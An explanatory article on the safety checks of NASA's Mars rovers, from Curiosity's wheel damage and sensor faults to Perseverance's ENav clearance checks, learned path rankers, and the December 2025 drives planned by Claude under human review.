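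Curiosity's most serious driving problem was wheel damage, which involved neither tall obstacles nor slip. On sol 490, its team discovered that rocks had torn holes in the rover's aluminium wheels. The rover had driven 4.6 km of the 20 km its designers intended, and Rankin and colleagues call the damage "mission-threatening".

Small, sharp rocks set firmly in the ground damaged Curiosity's wheels. All six wheels turned at constant speed, so when a front or middle wheel met a rock that would not move, the other wheels kept driving and forced it onto the sharp point. Such rocks could be far below the height that triggers the terrain check. A slip check could also miss them, because a rover can make full progress while its wheels are tearing. The damage also builds up over kilometres, so a check that tests one short step at a time is poorly suited to finding it.

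The team responded mostly by changing how it planned routes and drove the rover. Scientists reinterpreted images from orbit to predict where such rocks were likely, and the team planned routes around them. Engineers tried driving backwards, which puts less force on the front and middle wheels, but the extra turning on the spot cancelled the benefit. In April 2017 they approved software that adjusts each wheel's speed to suit the ground. When one wheel climbs a rock, the others slow down so that they push it less.

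The team also photographs the wheels every 500 m. Tests on Earth had suggested that a single wheel would have four broken treads 5 km after the first one broke. Curiosity had two broken treads on one wheel and one on another. The new software may not explain all of the difference. Rankin and colleagues note that the ground may have been gentler than the tests assumed.

### Faults in the measurements

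A check can also fail because its measurements are wrong. On sol 235, Opportunity's camera images showed two small rocks and the rover's large shadow. The odometry program found more points to track on the shadow than on the rocks. Because the shadow moved with the rover, the program miscalculated the rover's movement. Planners have since had to consider where the shadow will fall.

Testing on Earth had concealed another weakness. Visual odometry seemed to work well with the wide-angle Hazcams, but engineers later realised that in their indoor test area the program had largely been tracking features on the walls. Mars had no walls to track, and features on the nearby ground changed apparent size too much between wide-angle images for the program to follow them. The rovers had to use the Navcams instead.

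Curiosity lost its camera-based checks for months. After a computer fault around sol 200, its team switched to the backup computer, which has its own set of cameras. The backup Navcams produced unusually sparse stereo data, and the team eventually found that the cameras rotated slightly as their temperature changed. Because stereo matching searches along a single row of pixels, even a small rotation can move the correct match out of that row. In images 256 pixels across, a tilt of less than a fifth of a degree shifts the view by one pixel.

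Engineers made a new camera model for each degree between −60 and +20 °C, and the rover now picks the model that fits the current temperature. They restored visual odometry, guarded driving and autonomous navigation on sol 335. One fault had disabled all three because the terrain check and the slip check, although they defined danger differently, depended on the same Navcams.

On sols 122 to 124, Curiosity rejected correct visual odometry measurements. Its software compares each visual odometry result with data from the inertial measurement unit, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers that tracks how the rover turns and tilts, and discards the result if the two differ by more than 1 degree. This happened once on each of the three sols, when the two differed in pitch by 1.1 to 2.2 degrees.

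Maimone explains that engineers tended to trust the inertial unit, especially over short distances. When they investigated, they found that visual odometry had been right. A wrong setting had made the software ignore changes in the rover's tilt during high acceleration. Comparing the two sensors had revealed a fault but could not show which sensor's estimate was wrong, so the engineers had defaulted to trusting the inertial unit.

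### Perseverance on Summerland Trail

Perseverance uses visual odometry for more than 99 percent of its driving, so it can detect slip almost everywhere, but this did not make slippery ground easier to predict. In autumn 2024 its team chose a route up the rim of Jezero Crater and named it Summerland Trail. NASA (2024) described it at the time as a "relatively obstacle-free path".

The hill sloped at 15 to 20 degrees at first. Maimone, Verma and colleagues write in *Roving on the Edge* that planners had expected an easy crossing, because the slope was moderate and the surface resembled ground that both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. The soil was much looser. NASASpaceflight's *Perseverance faces challenges climbing to crater rim as sample tube supply dwindles* (2024) describes loosely packed dust and sand under thin, brittle crusts. On many days the rover covered half the distance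 it would have covered on better ground, and on one day it covered only 20 percent of the planned route.

Slip ended many of the drives, even after the team raised the limits. On 3 October the planners began testing alternatives, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Looks Back While Climbing Slippery Slope*. They had the rover drive backwards, zigzag across the slope and keep closer to the trail's northern edge, where rocks poked through the soil. It eventually reached the firmer ground and climbed to the top. The whole episode lasted from sol 1283 to sol 1305, or 28 September to 21 October 2024. (*Roving on the Edge* gives the year of the last date as 2025, but NASA's *Perseverance Drives Backward Up Jezero Crater's Rim* dates sol 1299 to 15 October 2024.)

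Twenty years after Spirit and Opportunity landed, experienced people with better images still misjudged sand by its appearance. The slip limits kept the mistake from becoming another five-week rescue, but the rover had to make many short drives. Some slopes remained impassable. At Midtoya, Perseverance slipped more than 94 percent on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock.

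### The override on sol 1347

A few weeks later, Perseverance had the opposite problem on ground that was firm but had almost nothing for its cameras to track. Along a 75 m stretch near the top of the rim, visual odometry failed 34 times over three drives. On sol 1342 alone, it failed 21 times in 50 m. The rover stops after repeated failures, and the first two drives ended early.

Up to December 2025, visual odometry had succeeded in 99.83 percent of attempts over the whole mission. But 42 percent of the failures happened on this one stretch, which made up less than 0.2 percent of the distance driven. Failures that depend on the terrain come in clusters, so an average success rate gives little idea of how the check will perform on any particular terrain.

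For the third drive, on sol 1347 (3 December 2024), planners switched off the standard response to odometry failures and wrote a looser rule into the day's commands, requiring one successful measurement every 20 m. Maimone and colleagues give two reasons. According to the mechanical design specifications, the rover can still free itself after 20 m of wheel travel without progress. The ground on the previous drives had also been firm, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in.

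Both reasons were independent of the measurement that was failing. The planners also had better evidence about the ground than on Summerland Trail, because the rover had already driven on this surface and they were not relying on appearance alone. The rule still accepted more risk than usual. If the rover had broken through a crust, as Spirit did, it could have spun its wheels for up to 20 m before the missing measurement stopped it. Odometry kept failing for the first 26 m of the drive, then returned to normal when the rover reached ground with more visible detail.

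## Perseverance: a fixed clearance check behind a planner that can be learned

Perseverance's path-planning software, Enhanced Navigation (ENav), ranks candidate paths, mainly by how quickly they lead to the goal, then runs a separate safety test on the best-ranked ones. Spirit and Opportunity used the same score for each patch of ground both to choose paths and to reject them. Because ENav separates ranking from the safety test, engineers can replace the ranking with a learned model and leave the safety test unchanged.

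### Ranking, then checking

ENav builds its map from images taken by the Navcams on the mast. In each planning cycle, Curiosity typically uses three Navcam pairs pointing in different directions and one front Hazcam pair, all at 256 by 256 pixels. Perseverance uses a single Navcam pair at 1,280 by 960 pixels (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020, *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*). The single pair gives Perseverance about five times as many distance measurements and saves the time Curiosity spends turning its mast, but it covers about 90 degrees instead of 125.

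A second computer, with a chip configured for image processing, turns the pictures into distances and runs visual odometry. The main computer keeps a height map centred on the rover. Visual odometry gives accurate positions, so ENav can merge new heights with older ones. GESTALT, the older program, graded each set of measurements separately and merged the grades, since errors in the rover's position would have produced false steps in a merged height map.

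*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how ENav then evaluates candidate paths. In the paper's default set-up, each path starts with one of 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), followed by two 3 m arcs, each with one of 11 curvatures. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, reaching about 6 m ahead. ENav gives each path a cost based on driving time, the slope and roughness of the ground, and the estimated cost of getting from the end of the path to the goal.

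The safety test is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE. Starting with the lowest-cost path, ACE tests the rover's position every 25 cm, so a full 6 m path takes 24 tests. If a path fails, ENav moves on to the next. Even after a path passes, ENav keeps checking others until it has run a set number of tests, 275 by default, then picks the best path that passed. The rover drives only the first metre, or turns at most 30 degrees, before the cycle repeats.

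Each test takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Testing all 1,694 paths would take more than three minutes, so the order of testing matters. A poor ranking makes the rover stop and wait, which the engineers call "overthinking", but every path still has to pass ACE.

### Bounding where the rover could end up

GESTALT required a rover-sized disc to be clear of obstacles, so it rejected paths on which a rock would have passed harmlessly between the wheels. To approve such a path, a program has to predict how high the body will sit when all six wheels rest on uneven ground. Calculating this exactly requires simulating how the suspension settles through repeated approximation, which is too slow for the rover's computer.

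ACE, described in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), works out the worst case instead. It draws a box on the map around each wheel, large enough to contain every point where that wheel might touch the ground, and finds the lowest and highest ground in each box. The wheel must rest somewhere between those two heights.

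The program then passes these limits through the geometry of the suspension. Each side of the rover has three wheels on linked arms, and raising any wheel moves the joints steadily in one direction. The extremes therefore occur when every wheel is at its own highest or lowest point, and the program needs to consider only eight combinations on each side (2 × 2 × 2). The sideways tilt, for example, follows from the heights of the left and right joints:

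steepest tilt to the left = arcsin((highest right joint − lowest left joint) / distance between joints)

Finally, ACE compares the worst cases with four limits. The body must stay far enough above the ground, the tilt and the suspension angles must stay within their ranges, and the height difference inside any wheel's box must not be too large. The rover's reactive checks also monitor tilt and suspension angles during the drive, so ACE predicts some of the readings that would stop the wheels.

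A simplified cart shows how the method works and why it is strict. The cart has two wheels 2 m apart and a flat underside 1 m wide, 60 cm above the ground. The ground height ranges from 0 to 5 cm in the left wheel's box and from 0 to 20 cm in the right wheel's box. A rock 35 cm high lies between the boxes.

- The steepest tilt occurs with the left wheel at 0 and the right at 20 cm. It is arcsin(20/200), or 5.7 degrees, and lowers one edge of the underside by 5 cm.
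- The middle of the underside is lowest, at 60 cm, when both wheels are at 0.
- Combining the two puts the lowest edge at 55 cm, which leaves 20 cm above the rock.

The cart cannot be at its steepest tilt while its middle is at its lowest, because the wheel that tilts the cart also lifts its middle. The real clearance therefore never falls below about 25 cm. But the check combines the two extremes anyway, so it would refuse a safe path if the limit were 22 cm. ACE combines its bounds in a similar way, because working out which extremes can occur together would take longer.

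Like the designers of the earlier rovers' checks, Otsu and colleagues accept such false stops to avoid missed hazards. In one simulated drive, the upper bound on the rover's pitch reached about 10 degrees while the real pitch was about 1 degree. The bound can be this loose when a large rock lies in a wheel's box but the wheel passes beside it.

ACE still rejects far fewer safe paths than the older method. In simulations with rocks covering 10 percent of the ground, a planner with a GESTALT-like check reached its goal in 40 percent of runs. With ACE, the same planner succeeded in at least 95 percent, even when rocks covered 15 percent of the ground and the older method failed every time. (The GESTALT-like check was a reconstruction, not the flight software.)

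The bounds are reliable only if the terrain heights are accurate. In simulations with perfect terrain data, the rover's true position always fell within the bounds. When JPL's Athena test rover measured the ground with its own cameras over 130 m of driving, 1.26 percent of samples fell outside them. The largest error in clearance was 12 mm. Errors in stereo matching contributed, and tests on another rover showed that averaging the measured points in each map cell also contributed, because it smooths the surface. Widening the height range in every wheel's box by 15 mm at each end brought all the Athena samples within the bounds.

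The two stages treat missing measurements differently. The ranking gives unknown ground a moderate penalty, so a path can cross it and still rank well. But according to Otsu and colleagues, the rover's driving software does not let a wheel go onto unknown ground. That is stricter than the 2002 settings for GESTALT, which discouraged driving through unknown cells but still allowed it.

### Planning with a map two steps old

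Perseverance plans its next step while driving the current one, whereas Spirit and Opportunity stood still while they assessed the ground. This overlap more than doubles Perseverance's speed, but it also means the rover's map is always slightly out of date.

Suppose the rover drives in 1 m steps and is now on step 5. ENav is choosing step 6, and its newest heights come from pictures taken at the start of step 4. When step 6 begins, the rover will have driven 2 m since those pictures, which takes nearly 80 seconds at its average speed of about 93 m per hour.

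The main risk is that the rover will not be where ENav expects. Visual odometry has measured where step 5 began, but ENav has to predict where the step will end. If the wheels slip 20 percent, the rover stops 20 cm short, and a wheel may hit a rock it should have missed.

ENav compensates by enlarging the wheel boxes. An onboard model estimates slip from the slope of the ground, and the boxes grow to cover the places the rover might slide to. They are larger farther along the path, where the rover's position is less certain. However, slope is an imperfect guide to slip, as Spirit's drives had shown. On the loose soil of Summerland Trail, Perseverance's team had to introduce "slip tables" before it could make full use of autonomous navigation with slip limits above 50 percent.

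ENav checks the chosen step again just before the rover starts it, using a better estimate of the rover's position from recent inertial measurements but no new images. The recheck can therefore catch a path that has become unsafe because the rover slid, but not a change in the ground since the cameras last imaged it. On Mars, the rover's own wheels cause most such changes.

### What the Hazcams still do

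ENav's single image pair comes from the mast, so its routine check doesn't use the Hazcams. They mainly help people judge the rover's condition between drives. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that after a drive the rover sends back to Earth front and rear Hazcam pairs showing the ground under its wheels. An engineer checks that the rover is stable, that every wheel is on the ground and that no hazard is close by, then gives a "Go" or "No-Go" for the next drive. The Hazcams also photograph the robotic arm at work, and on sol 1456 one showed the drill after it had slipped on a rock.

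The descriptions of ENav don't mention a separate Hazcam veto during a drive. Perseverance's sensing is therefore less separate than Spirit's, whose onboard check used different cameras from the ones people mostly planned with. On Perseverance, people plan with Navcam images, ENav uses them to map the ground, and visual odometry uses them to track the rover's movement. Sunlight shining into the Navcams can affect all three, so the team usually schedules drives for when the Sun is high enough to stay out of view.

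### How much driving the check covers

Maimone and colleagues list the distance Perseverance had driven in each mode by sol 1710, in December 2025.

| Mode | What the onboard terrain check can do | Distance | Share of total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous avoidance | Steer around a hazard, or stop if no path passes | 31,857 m | 75.28% | 92.7 m/h |
| Unguarded | Nothing | 9,911 m | 23.42% | 82.5 m/h |
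| Guarded | Stop the drive | 257 m | 0.61% | 91.3 m/h |

The check could intervene on 76 percent of the distance Perseverance drove, compared with 28 percent for Spirit up to August 2005. The main reason is that Perseverance's autonomous drives are no slower on average than its unguarded ones, so its operators gain little by switching the check off. Curiosity, by contrast, slows from about 103 m per hour to 11 when it combines hazard avoidance with visual odometry.

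JPL also reports that Perseverance has driven over 90 percent of its distance autonomously. That figure includes some unguarded driving. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, count unguarded drives as autonomous if the rover built a terrain map along the way, even though it did not use the map. By sol 1265, such drives made up 15 percent of the total. The share of driving in which the check could stop the rover is a better measure of protection.

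As on the earlier rovers, a pure veto is rare. In autonomous mode, however, ACE does something similar many times per metre by rejecting paths that another part of ENav has generated. The two parts have separate code and criteria, but they use the same height map on the same computer, so errors in the map affect both.

The effect of false stops on driving distance became clear in March 2024. ENav had started the mission with a tilt limit of 16 degrees, based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. This was enough for nearly all the driving on the crater floor. Then, from sol 1096 to sol 1159, the ground was too steep or too rocky for ENav to find paths. People planned 35 drives instead, which averaged 43 m each, compared with 130 m for ENav's drives elsewhere. At 130 m per drive, ENav would have covered the same distance in about 12 drives. After simulations showed that performance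 would not suffer, engineers relaxed the limits and updated the software.

Uncertainty about position can also block a safe route. On sol 385, ENav had to steer the rover between two craters that people had marked as keep-out zones. After about 470 m without a position fix from Earth, ENav could no longer guarantee that the rover would stay out of both zones, so the rover stopped, as the team had expected.

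### Searching against an imperfect check

A check that works well on one proposal can do much worse when a planner makes many. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1 percent of unsafe paths. If a person proposes one unsafe path, it has a 1 percent chance of getting through. If a planner tries 50 unsafe paths, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

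| Unsafe paths tried | At least one passes, if the check misses 1% | At least one passes, if it misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

A planner that keeps proposing paths until one passes can get an unsafe path through the check, even if the planner isn't adversarial and has no information about how the check works. The risk is greatest where no safe path exists, because any path the check approves there is unsafe.

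In simulations of difficult terrain, ENav averaged 377 ACE tests per cycle, equivalent to about 16 full paths, and it plans again after every metre. Most of those paths may be safe, and the check's errors on them are not independent, because many of the paths cross the same ground. If 50 paths all cross one rock, and the check has a 1 percent chance of missing that rock on all of them, the overall risk of missing it stays at 1 percent, but when the check does miss it, trying more paths offers no protection.

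Conservative bounds protect well against errors in predicting how the rover will settle. If the bounds cover every position the rover could settle into, the check's miss rate for that kind of error is zero, however long the planner searches. An approximate check with a low average error lacks this protection, because a search can find the few cases where the error is large. Otsu and colleagues found that fitting a plane to the ground consistently overestimated clearance on curved terrain, which is the kind of error a search would exploit.

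The guarantee does not cover errors in the map, which is why the 15 mm margin matters. All the Athena samples fell within the widened bounds, but the test covered only 130 m, while Perseverance has driven more than 42 km.

The search also tends to select paths that barely pass the check. Abcouwer and colleagues suggest that ACE is likely to find narrow safe paths "that disappear once slip occurs", leaving the rover to back up or turn sharply. Larger wheel boxes help by requiring a gap wide enough for every position the rover might slide to, but only if the slip estimate is right.

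Bounds cannot help with a danger that ACE does not measure, such as loose sand. The ranking may even favour smooth sand, which has a low roughness score and few rocks, so people still have to mark suspected sand traps as keep-out zones. A height map also cannot distinguish a loose stone from the tip of a buried one. On sols 896 and 897, Perseverance's steering stalled against rocks that would not move because most of each one was underground, which led the team to compare them to icebergs.

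### Rankers that learn to predict the check

Better ranking reduces the number of failed attempts. Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from a height map where the rover would fail ACE's check. They ran ACE on 12,000 simulated maps, with the rover facing eight directions in each cell, and used the results as the correct answers for training. The network's predictions matched ACE's results about 95 percent of the time on maps it had not seen.

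A network with a 5 percent error rate is useful for ranking paths, but it would be far too unreliable for the final safety check. If the network favours a path that ACE then refuses, ENav loses time, and if it ranks a safe path too low, the rover may take a longer route. In simulations of difficult terrain, the share of cycles in which the rover might have to stop to finish planning fell from 20 percent to 7 percent. The rover reached its goal in 72.5 percent of trials, up from 69.9 percent, but the difference was within the margin of error.

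No trial failed because the rover broke a safety limit. With 780 trials on difficult terrain for each set-up, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4 percent. The network also learns ACE's mistakes. If ACE wrongly passes a certain kind of ground, the network will tend to rank that ground highly, and the final check will not catch the mistake.

*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on terrain reconstructed from two of Perseverance's real drives. On the first, from sol 122, the average number of ACE tests per cycle fell from 284 to 43. On the second, from sol 178, it fell from 271 to 28, close to the tenfold reduction the paper highlights.

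Much of that reduction came from a difference in settings. The standard planner had to run at least 275 tests per cycle even after it had found a safe path, while MLNav could stop at the first safe path. Without that minimum, in tests on simulated terrain, MLNav needed 39 tests instead of 74 on easy ground and 90 instead of 216 on difficult ground, so the network alone roughly halved the number of tests. Using the saved time to consider more varied paths raised the success rate on difficult ground to 78.8 percent.

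Neither ranker appears to have flown. Daftry and colleagues left a test on a rover on Earth to future work, and Maimone and colleagues mention no learned ranking in their account of Perseverance's software up to December 2025. (The generative model that planned a route that month did a different job, one that people on Earth normally do.)

### A model trained on wheel slip

The earlier rankers learned from ACE, so they could not learn about anything that ACE does not account for. In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead used records of how much the rover slipped. Their data cover about 500 sols and 45 km of Perseverance's driving, with 43,000 images. They projected the rover's wheel tracks onto images taken before it drove there, then matched each patch of ground in the tracks with how much the rover later slipped on it.

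Chiu and colleagues trained their model to rank patches by slip, because high slip was rare and a model that predicted the slip value could score well by always predicting a low one. Their model also learned to link each patch to the rover's tilt, suspension angles and acceleration. Features the rover had avoided, such as boulders and sand ripples, served as examples of bad ground.

For each point in an image, the model predicts three slip values: a low one (the 10th percentile), a middle one (the median) and a high one (the 90th percentile). The hazard score is the larger of two numbers:

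hazard = max(high − low, median)

For example, if the model predicts 40 percent slip on one patch, with a range of 30 to 50 percent, the score is 0.40. If it predicts 10 percent on another, with a range of 5 to 50 percent, the score is 0.45. The second patch gets the worse score because the prediction for it is less certain.

On 35 sols held out of training, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.874, meaning it gave a randomly chosen unsafe point a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 87.4 percent of the time. The best of three earlier methods reached 0.816. Points counted as unsafe if they were in roughly the top tenth for slip or were on protruding rocks. At the threshold the researchers used, the model found 69.5 percent of unsafe points, and about one in six of its warnings was false. These rates do not show how often the model would miss an unsafe path, because a path crosses many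 points, but they are much too poor for the model to replace ACE.

ENav adds the learned score to the cost of each map cell, which changes the order in which ACE checks paths. A second rule marks a cell as impassable if its score exceeds a maximum, and a new fault stops the rover if it tries to cross such a cell. ACE then tests the remaining paths as before. The model can therefore rule out paths that ACE would accept, but it cannot override ACE's rejection of a path.

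This arrangement adds a check that defines danger differently, since the model assesses the ground's appearance and ACE assesses its shape. But the new check is not independent of the new ranking, because both use the same score. If the model misclassifies loose sand as firm ground, the sand will rank well, fall within the learned limit, and pass ACE if it is smooth and fairly level, leaving only the slip check.

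Two features of the design make such mistakes more likely. First, the slip data come only from ground that people or ENav rated safe enough to drive on, so they include few examples of severe slip. The uncertainty term in the score is meant to compensate for this, but it may not help where a firm-looking crust hides loose sand. Second, ENav averages the score over the area of each map cell, so good ground can mask a small patch of bad ground. GESTALT avoided a similar problem by keeping the lowest of its three scores.

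Chiu and colleagues tested the system on a rover on Earth with the same mobility system as Perseverance. They had trained the model only on images from Mars, yet the rover steered around several boulders. The ground was mostly flat, and the obstacles were large rocks, which a geometric check can usually detect by itself. The test showed that the model could work with ENav and cope with unfamiliar scenery, but not that it could keep a rover out of slippery sand. The team does not report how many runs it made or compare them with runs without the model.

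The model ran on a separate graphics processor because the test rover's computer was not powerful enough. Perseverance's main processor runs at 133 MHz and spends about half its capacity on routine tasks. Perseverance also has a commercial processor, more than 20 times as fast, which it uses to find its position on maps made from orbit. That processor's memory has developed faults, so the team runs the positioning program more than once and accepts an answer only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 cm. This check can catch random memory errors, but it would not catch a learned model misjudging a patch of sand, because the model would give the same wrong answer each time.

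## The December 2025 drives planned by Claude

The learned rankers built for ENav choose among paths a few metres long. Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, has planned longer routes on Mars. NASA JPL reports that Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude on 8 and 10 December 2025 (sols 1707 and 1709), covering 210 m and then 246 m.

Claude did work normally done by JPL's rover drivers, the engineers who plan each route as a series of waypoints. A waypoint is a fixed location where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 m apart.

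### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed slope data from elevation models and pictures from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path among them.

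Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based format that dates from Spirit and Opportunity. The finished route was coarser. NASA JPL counts seven waypoints on its map of the second drive, about one every 35 m. Neither organisation explains how the segments became waypoints.

Claude's self-criticism was the least independent check on these drives, because the same model reread the same images. It could catch a waypoint that conflicted with something visible from orbit, but it could not detect a rock that the images didn't show. Maimone and colleagues mention a HiRISE map with pixels 50 cm wide that was sent to the rover that month for another purpose. At that scale, a rock 20 cm square fills 16 percent of a pixel.

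### A virtual copy of the rover

The engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and examined more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL describes these as telemetry, the readings a rover reports about itself, and says the check was meant to ensure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

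The simulation modeled how the rover and its software respond to commands, which the orbital images could not show. It could reveal an instruction that the software would reject or a turn that would leave the rover in the wrong place. The engineers could then withhold the plan.

Neither organisation describes the simulation's terrain model, which determines how much the simulation could reveal about the ground. If the terrain came from the same orbital images, any rock too small for Claude to see would also be missing from the simulation, and the virtual rover would drive over the spot unhindered. Modelling half a million variables lets engineers follow the vehicle's behaviour closely but adds no information about the ground. Neither organisation reports whether the simulation led to any changes.

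### Ripples beside a narrow corridor

The rover drivers also reviewed the plans and could change or reject any part before transmission. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes and describes one, where Claude's route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The drivers had ground-level photographs from Perseverance that Claude had not seen. These showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers decided to "split the route more precisely" there. The phrase could mean that they drew a more exact line between the ripples or divided the route into shorter segments.

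Anthropic is the only source for this correction. It has an interest in making its model look good, so it has little reason to invent a flaw in the model's work. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two drives included the corridor, or whether the original route would have taken a wheel onto the sand.

Claude already treated ripples as hazards, as the drivers did, but it could not see clearly where the ripples ended. In the images that ENav uses, 1,280 pixels span about 90 degrees, so each pixel covers a width of roughly 1.2 cm at a distance of 10 m. Each pixel of the orbital map covers 50 cm, about 40 times as much. Images from the mast camera also show the ripples from the side, which makes their height and shape easier to judge.

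Rereading a blurred image helps only with the reader's own mistakes. Suppose several people independently estimate where a ripple ends and average their answers. The typical error is then

error = √(image error² + reading error² / number of readings)

Suppose the orbital image misplaces the edge by 50 cm and each reader adds an error of 20 cm. One reading is then off by about 54 cm, and the average of four by about 51 cm. More readings cannot bring the error below 50 cm. If a ground-level image misplaces the edge by 5 cm, a single reading of it is off by about 21 cm. A vehicle 3 m wide has 50 cm to spare on each side of a 4 m corridor, so the orbital error would use up the whole margin and the ground-level error less than half of it. A model that rereads its own plan may do worse than the four readers, because it can repeat the same misreading.

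The drivers had different images from Claude and also had years of practice at judging sand. Comparing Claude's route with one it planned from the ground-level images would separate the effect of the images from that of experience, but neither organisation reports trying this. Anthropic's explanation is that the drivers' images gave a clearer view, which fits the difference in resolution.

NASA JPL said in its release that Claude worked from "the same imagery and data" as the people who normally plan the routes. But Anthropic says that human operators combine orbital images with images from the rover, and that Claude had not seen the ground-level images. The two statements are compatible if JPL meant the orbital data used to lay out a long route. JPL's list of Claude's inputs supports this reading, because it names only the HiRISE images and the slope data. If Claude had seen everything the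 drivers saw, their review would have been a second check of the same evidence.

Giving Claude the ground-level images too would probably improve its routes, but the drivers would lose part of their advantage as reviewers. As an invented example, suppose Claude now makes a dangerous mistake on 4 percent of routes and the drivers miss a tenth of those mistakes, so 0.4 percent of routes go out with one. If the extra images cut Claude's mistakes to 1 percent of routes, but the drivers miss half of them, the figure rises to 0.5 percent. The real change could go either way, so a team that improves a planner also needs to measure how well the reviewers catch the remaining mistakes.

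### What the rover could refuse

After transmission, only Perseverance's own software could intervene. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that on sol 1709 the rover drivers set the first stretch themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead, and Claude's waypoints guided the rest. NASA JPL said in its release that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which may be true of Claude's draft but not of everything the rover was told to do.

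The map also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the self-driving software could choose a path. They are stricter than keep-out zones, which leave the rover free to drive onto any overlooked hazard. NASA doesn't say whether Claude or the drivers drew the keep-in zones. If the edges were based on orbital images alone, a zone could have included part of a ripple.

Within the zones, the rover had stereo images, taken during the drive, that Claude lacked. JPL's *Perseverance Rover’s View of Crater Rim Drive* (2026) uses 53 Navcam pairs from the 2 hours and 35 minutes of driving on sol 1709, or one pair every 4.6 m on average. ENav normally replans after each metre, so the rover probably took more pairs than JPL used.

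JPL has not published a breakdown of the drive modes for either day, but evidence shows that the rover was choosing its own path at least part of the time. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the alternatives the software was evaluating on sol 1709 and the height map it was building.

The mission's totals point the same way for both days. Up to sol 1710, Perseverance had never driven more than 93.32 m unguarded or 39 m guarded in a single sol, according to Maimone and colleagues. Those two modes can therefore account for at most about 132 m of either drive. That leaves at least 78 m on sol 1707 and 114 m on sol 1709 for autonomous avoidance. (About 0.7 percent of the mission's distance falls outside the listed modes, so the inference is strong but not certain.)

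Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports that the rover stopped early or made a detour on either day. On the map of the second drive, the actual track follows the planned one closely, which rules out a large detour but not a small swerve around a rock. ENav almost certainly rejected some of its own candidate paths, as it does on ordinary drives, but it would have vetoed Claude's plan only if it had stopped the rover short of a waypoint because it could find no safe path there.

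The rover could also have stopped because it was unsure of its position, as it did between two craters on sol 385. Kuthunur (2026) reports in *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* that this uncertainty can exceed 35 m on longer drives. Even correct waypoints on a route planned from orbit are of little use if the rover is wrong about its own location.

Two months after Claude's drives, Perseverance began using its onboard computer to match its panoramas to an orbital map. The method takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within roughly 25 cm. In tests on images from 264 earlier stops, it found the right place every time. Sharing a map with the planner can help, because if the whole map is shifted by 2 m, the waypoints and the rover's estimated position shift together, and the rover still reaches the intended ground. But the matching would not correct a ripple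 that the planner had drawn too small.

### What two successful drives can show

The two drives showed that a general-purpose model could write commands the rover could execute, and that experienced drivers would accept its routes with small changes. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve route-planning time, but the saving will depend on how much review the drivers continue to do.

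The drives are poor evidence about an automatic veto because the rover followed routes that people had already corrected. Nobody knows what it would have done with Claude's original line between the ripples. ENav might well have judged a low ripple safe, because geometry alone doesn't capture slip, as Chiu and colleagues note. That would have left only the slip check. The one reported correction came from people who had better images and the authority to change the plan.

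Two drives are also too few to establish a failure rate, even for the whole arrangement with its human reviewers. If each drive fails independently with probability p, both succeed with probability (1 − p)², which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 78 percent. At 95 percent confidence, then, two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent would take about 300 consecutive drives without a failure. Experience with earlier human-planned drives and the people involved make a rate near 78 percent implausible, but these two successes alone do not.

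Testing the veto would require plans known to be unsafe. Engineers could take Claude's uncorrected routes, add hazards that orbital images cannot show, and run the routes on a test rover on Earth without the drivers' review. They could then count how many unsafe routes the onboard software stopped and how many safe ones it refused. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports such a test.

### Language models and rover routes in 2026

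As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of another Mars drive planned by a language model. In August, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes. In October, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) said that rover planners on Earth choose the waypoints. By then Perseverance had driven 45.22 km, of which Claude's two drives made up about 1 percent. Other news about AI on the rover concerns different work, such as software that schedules the rover's activities to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

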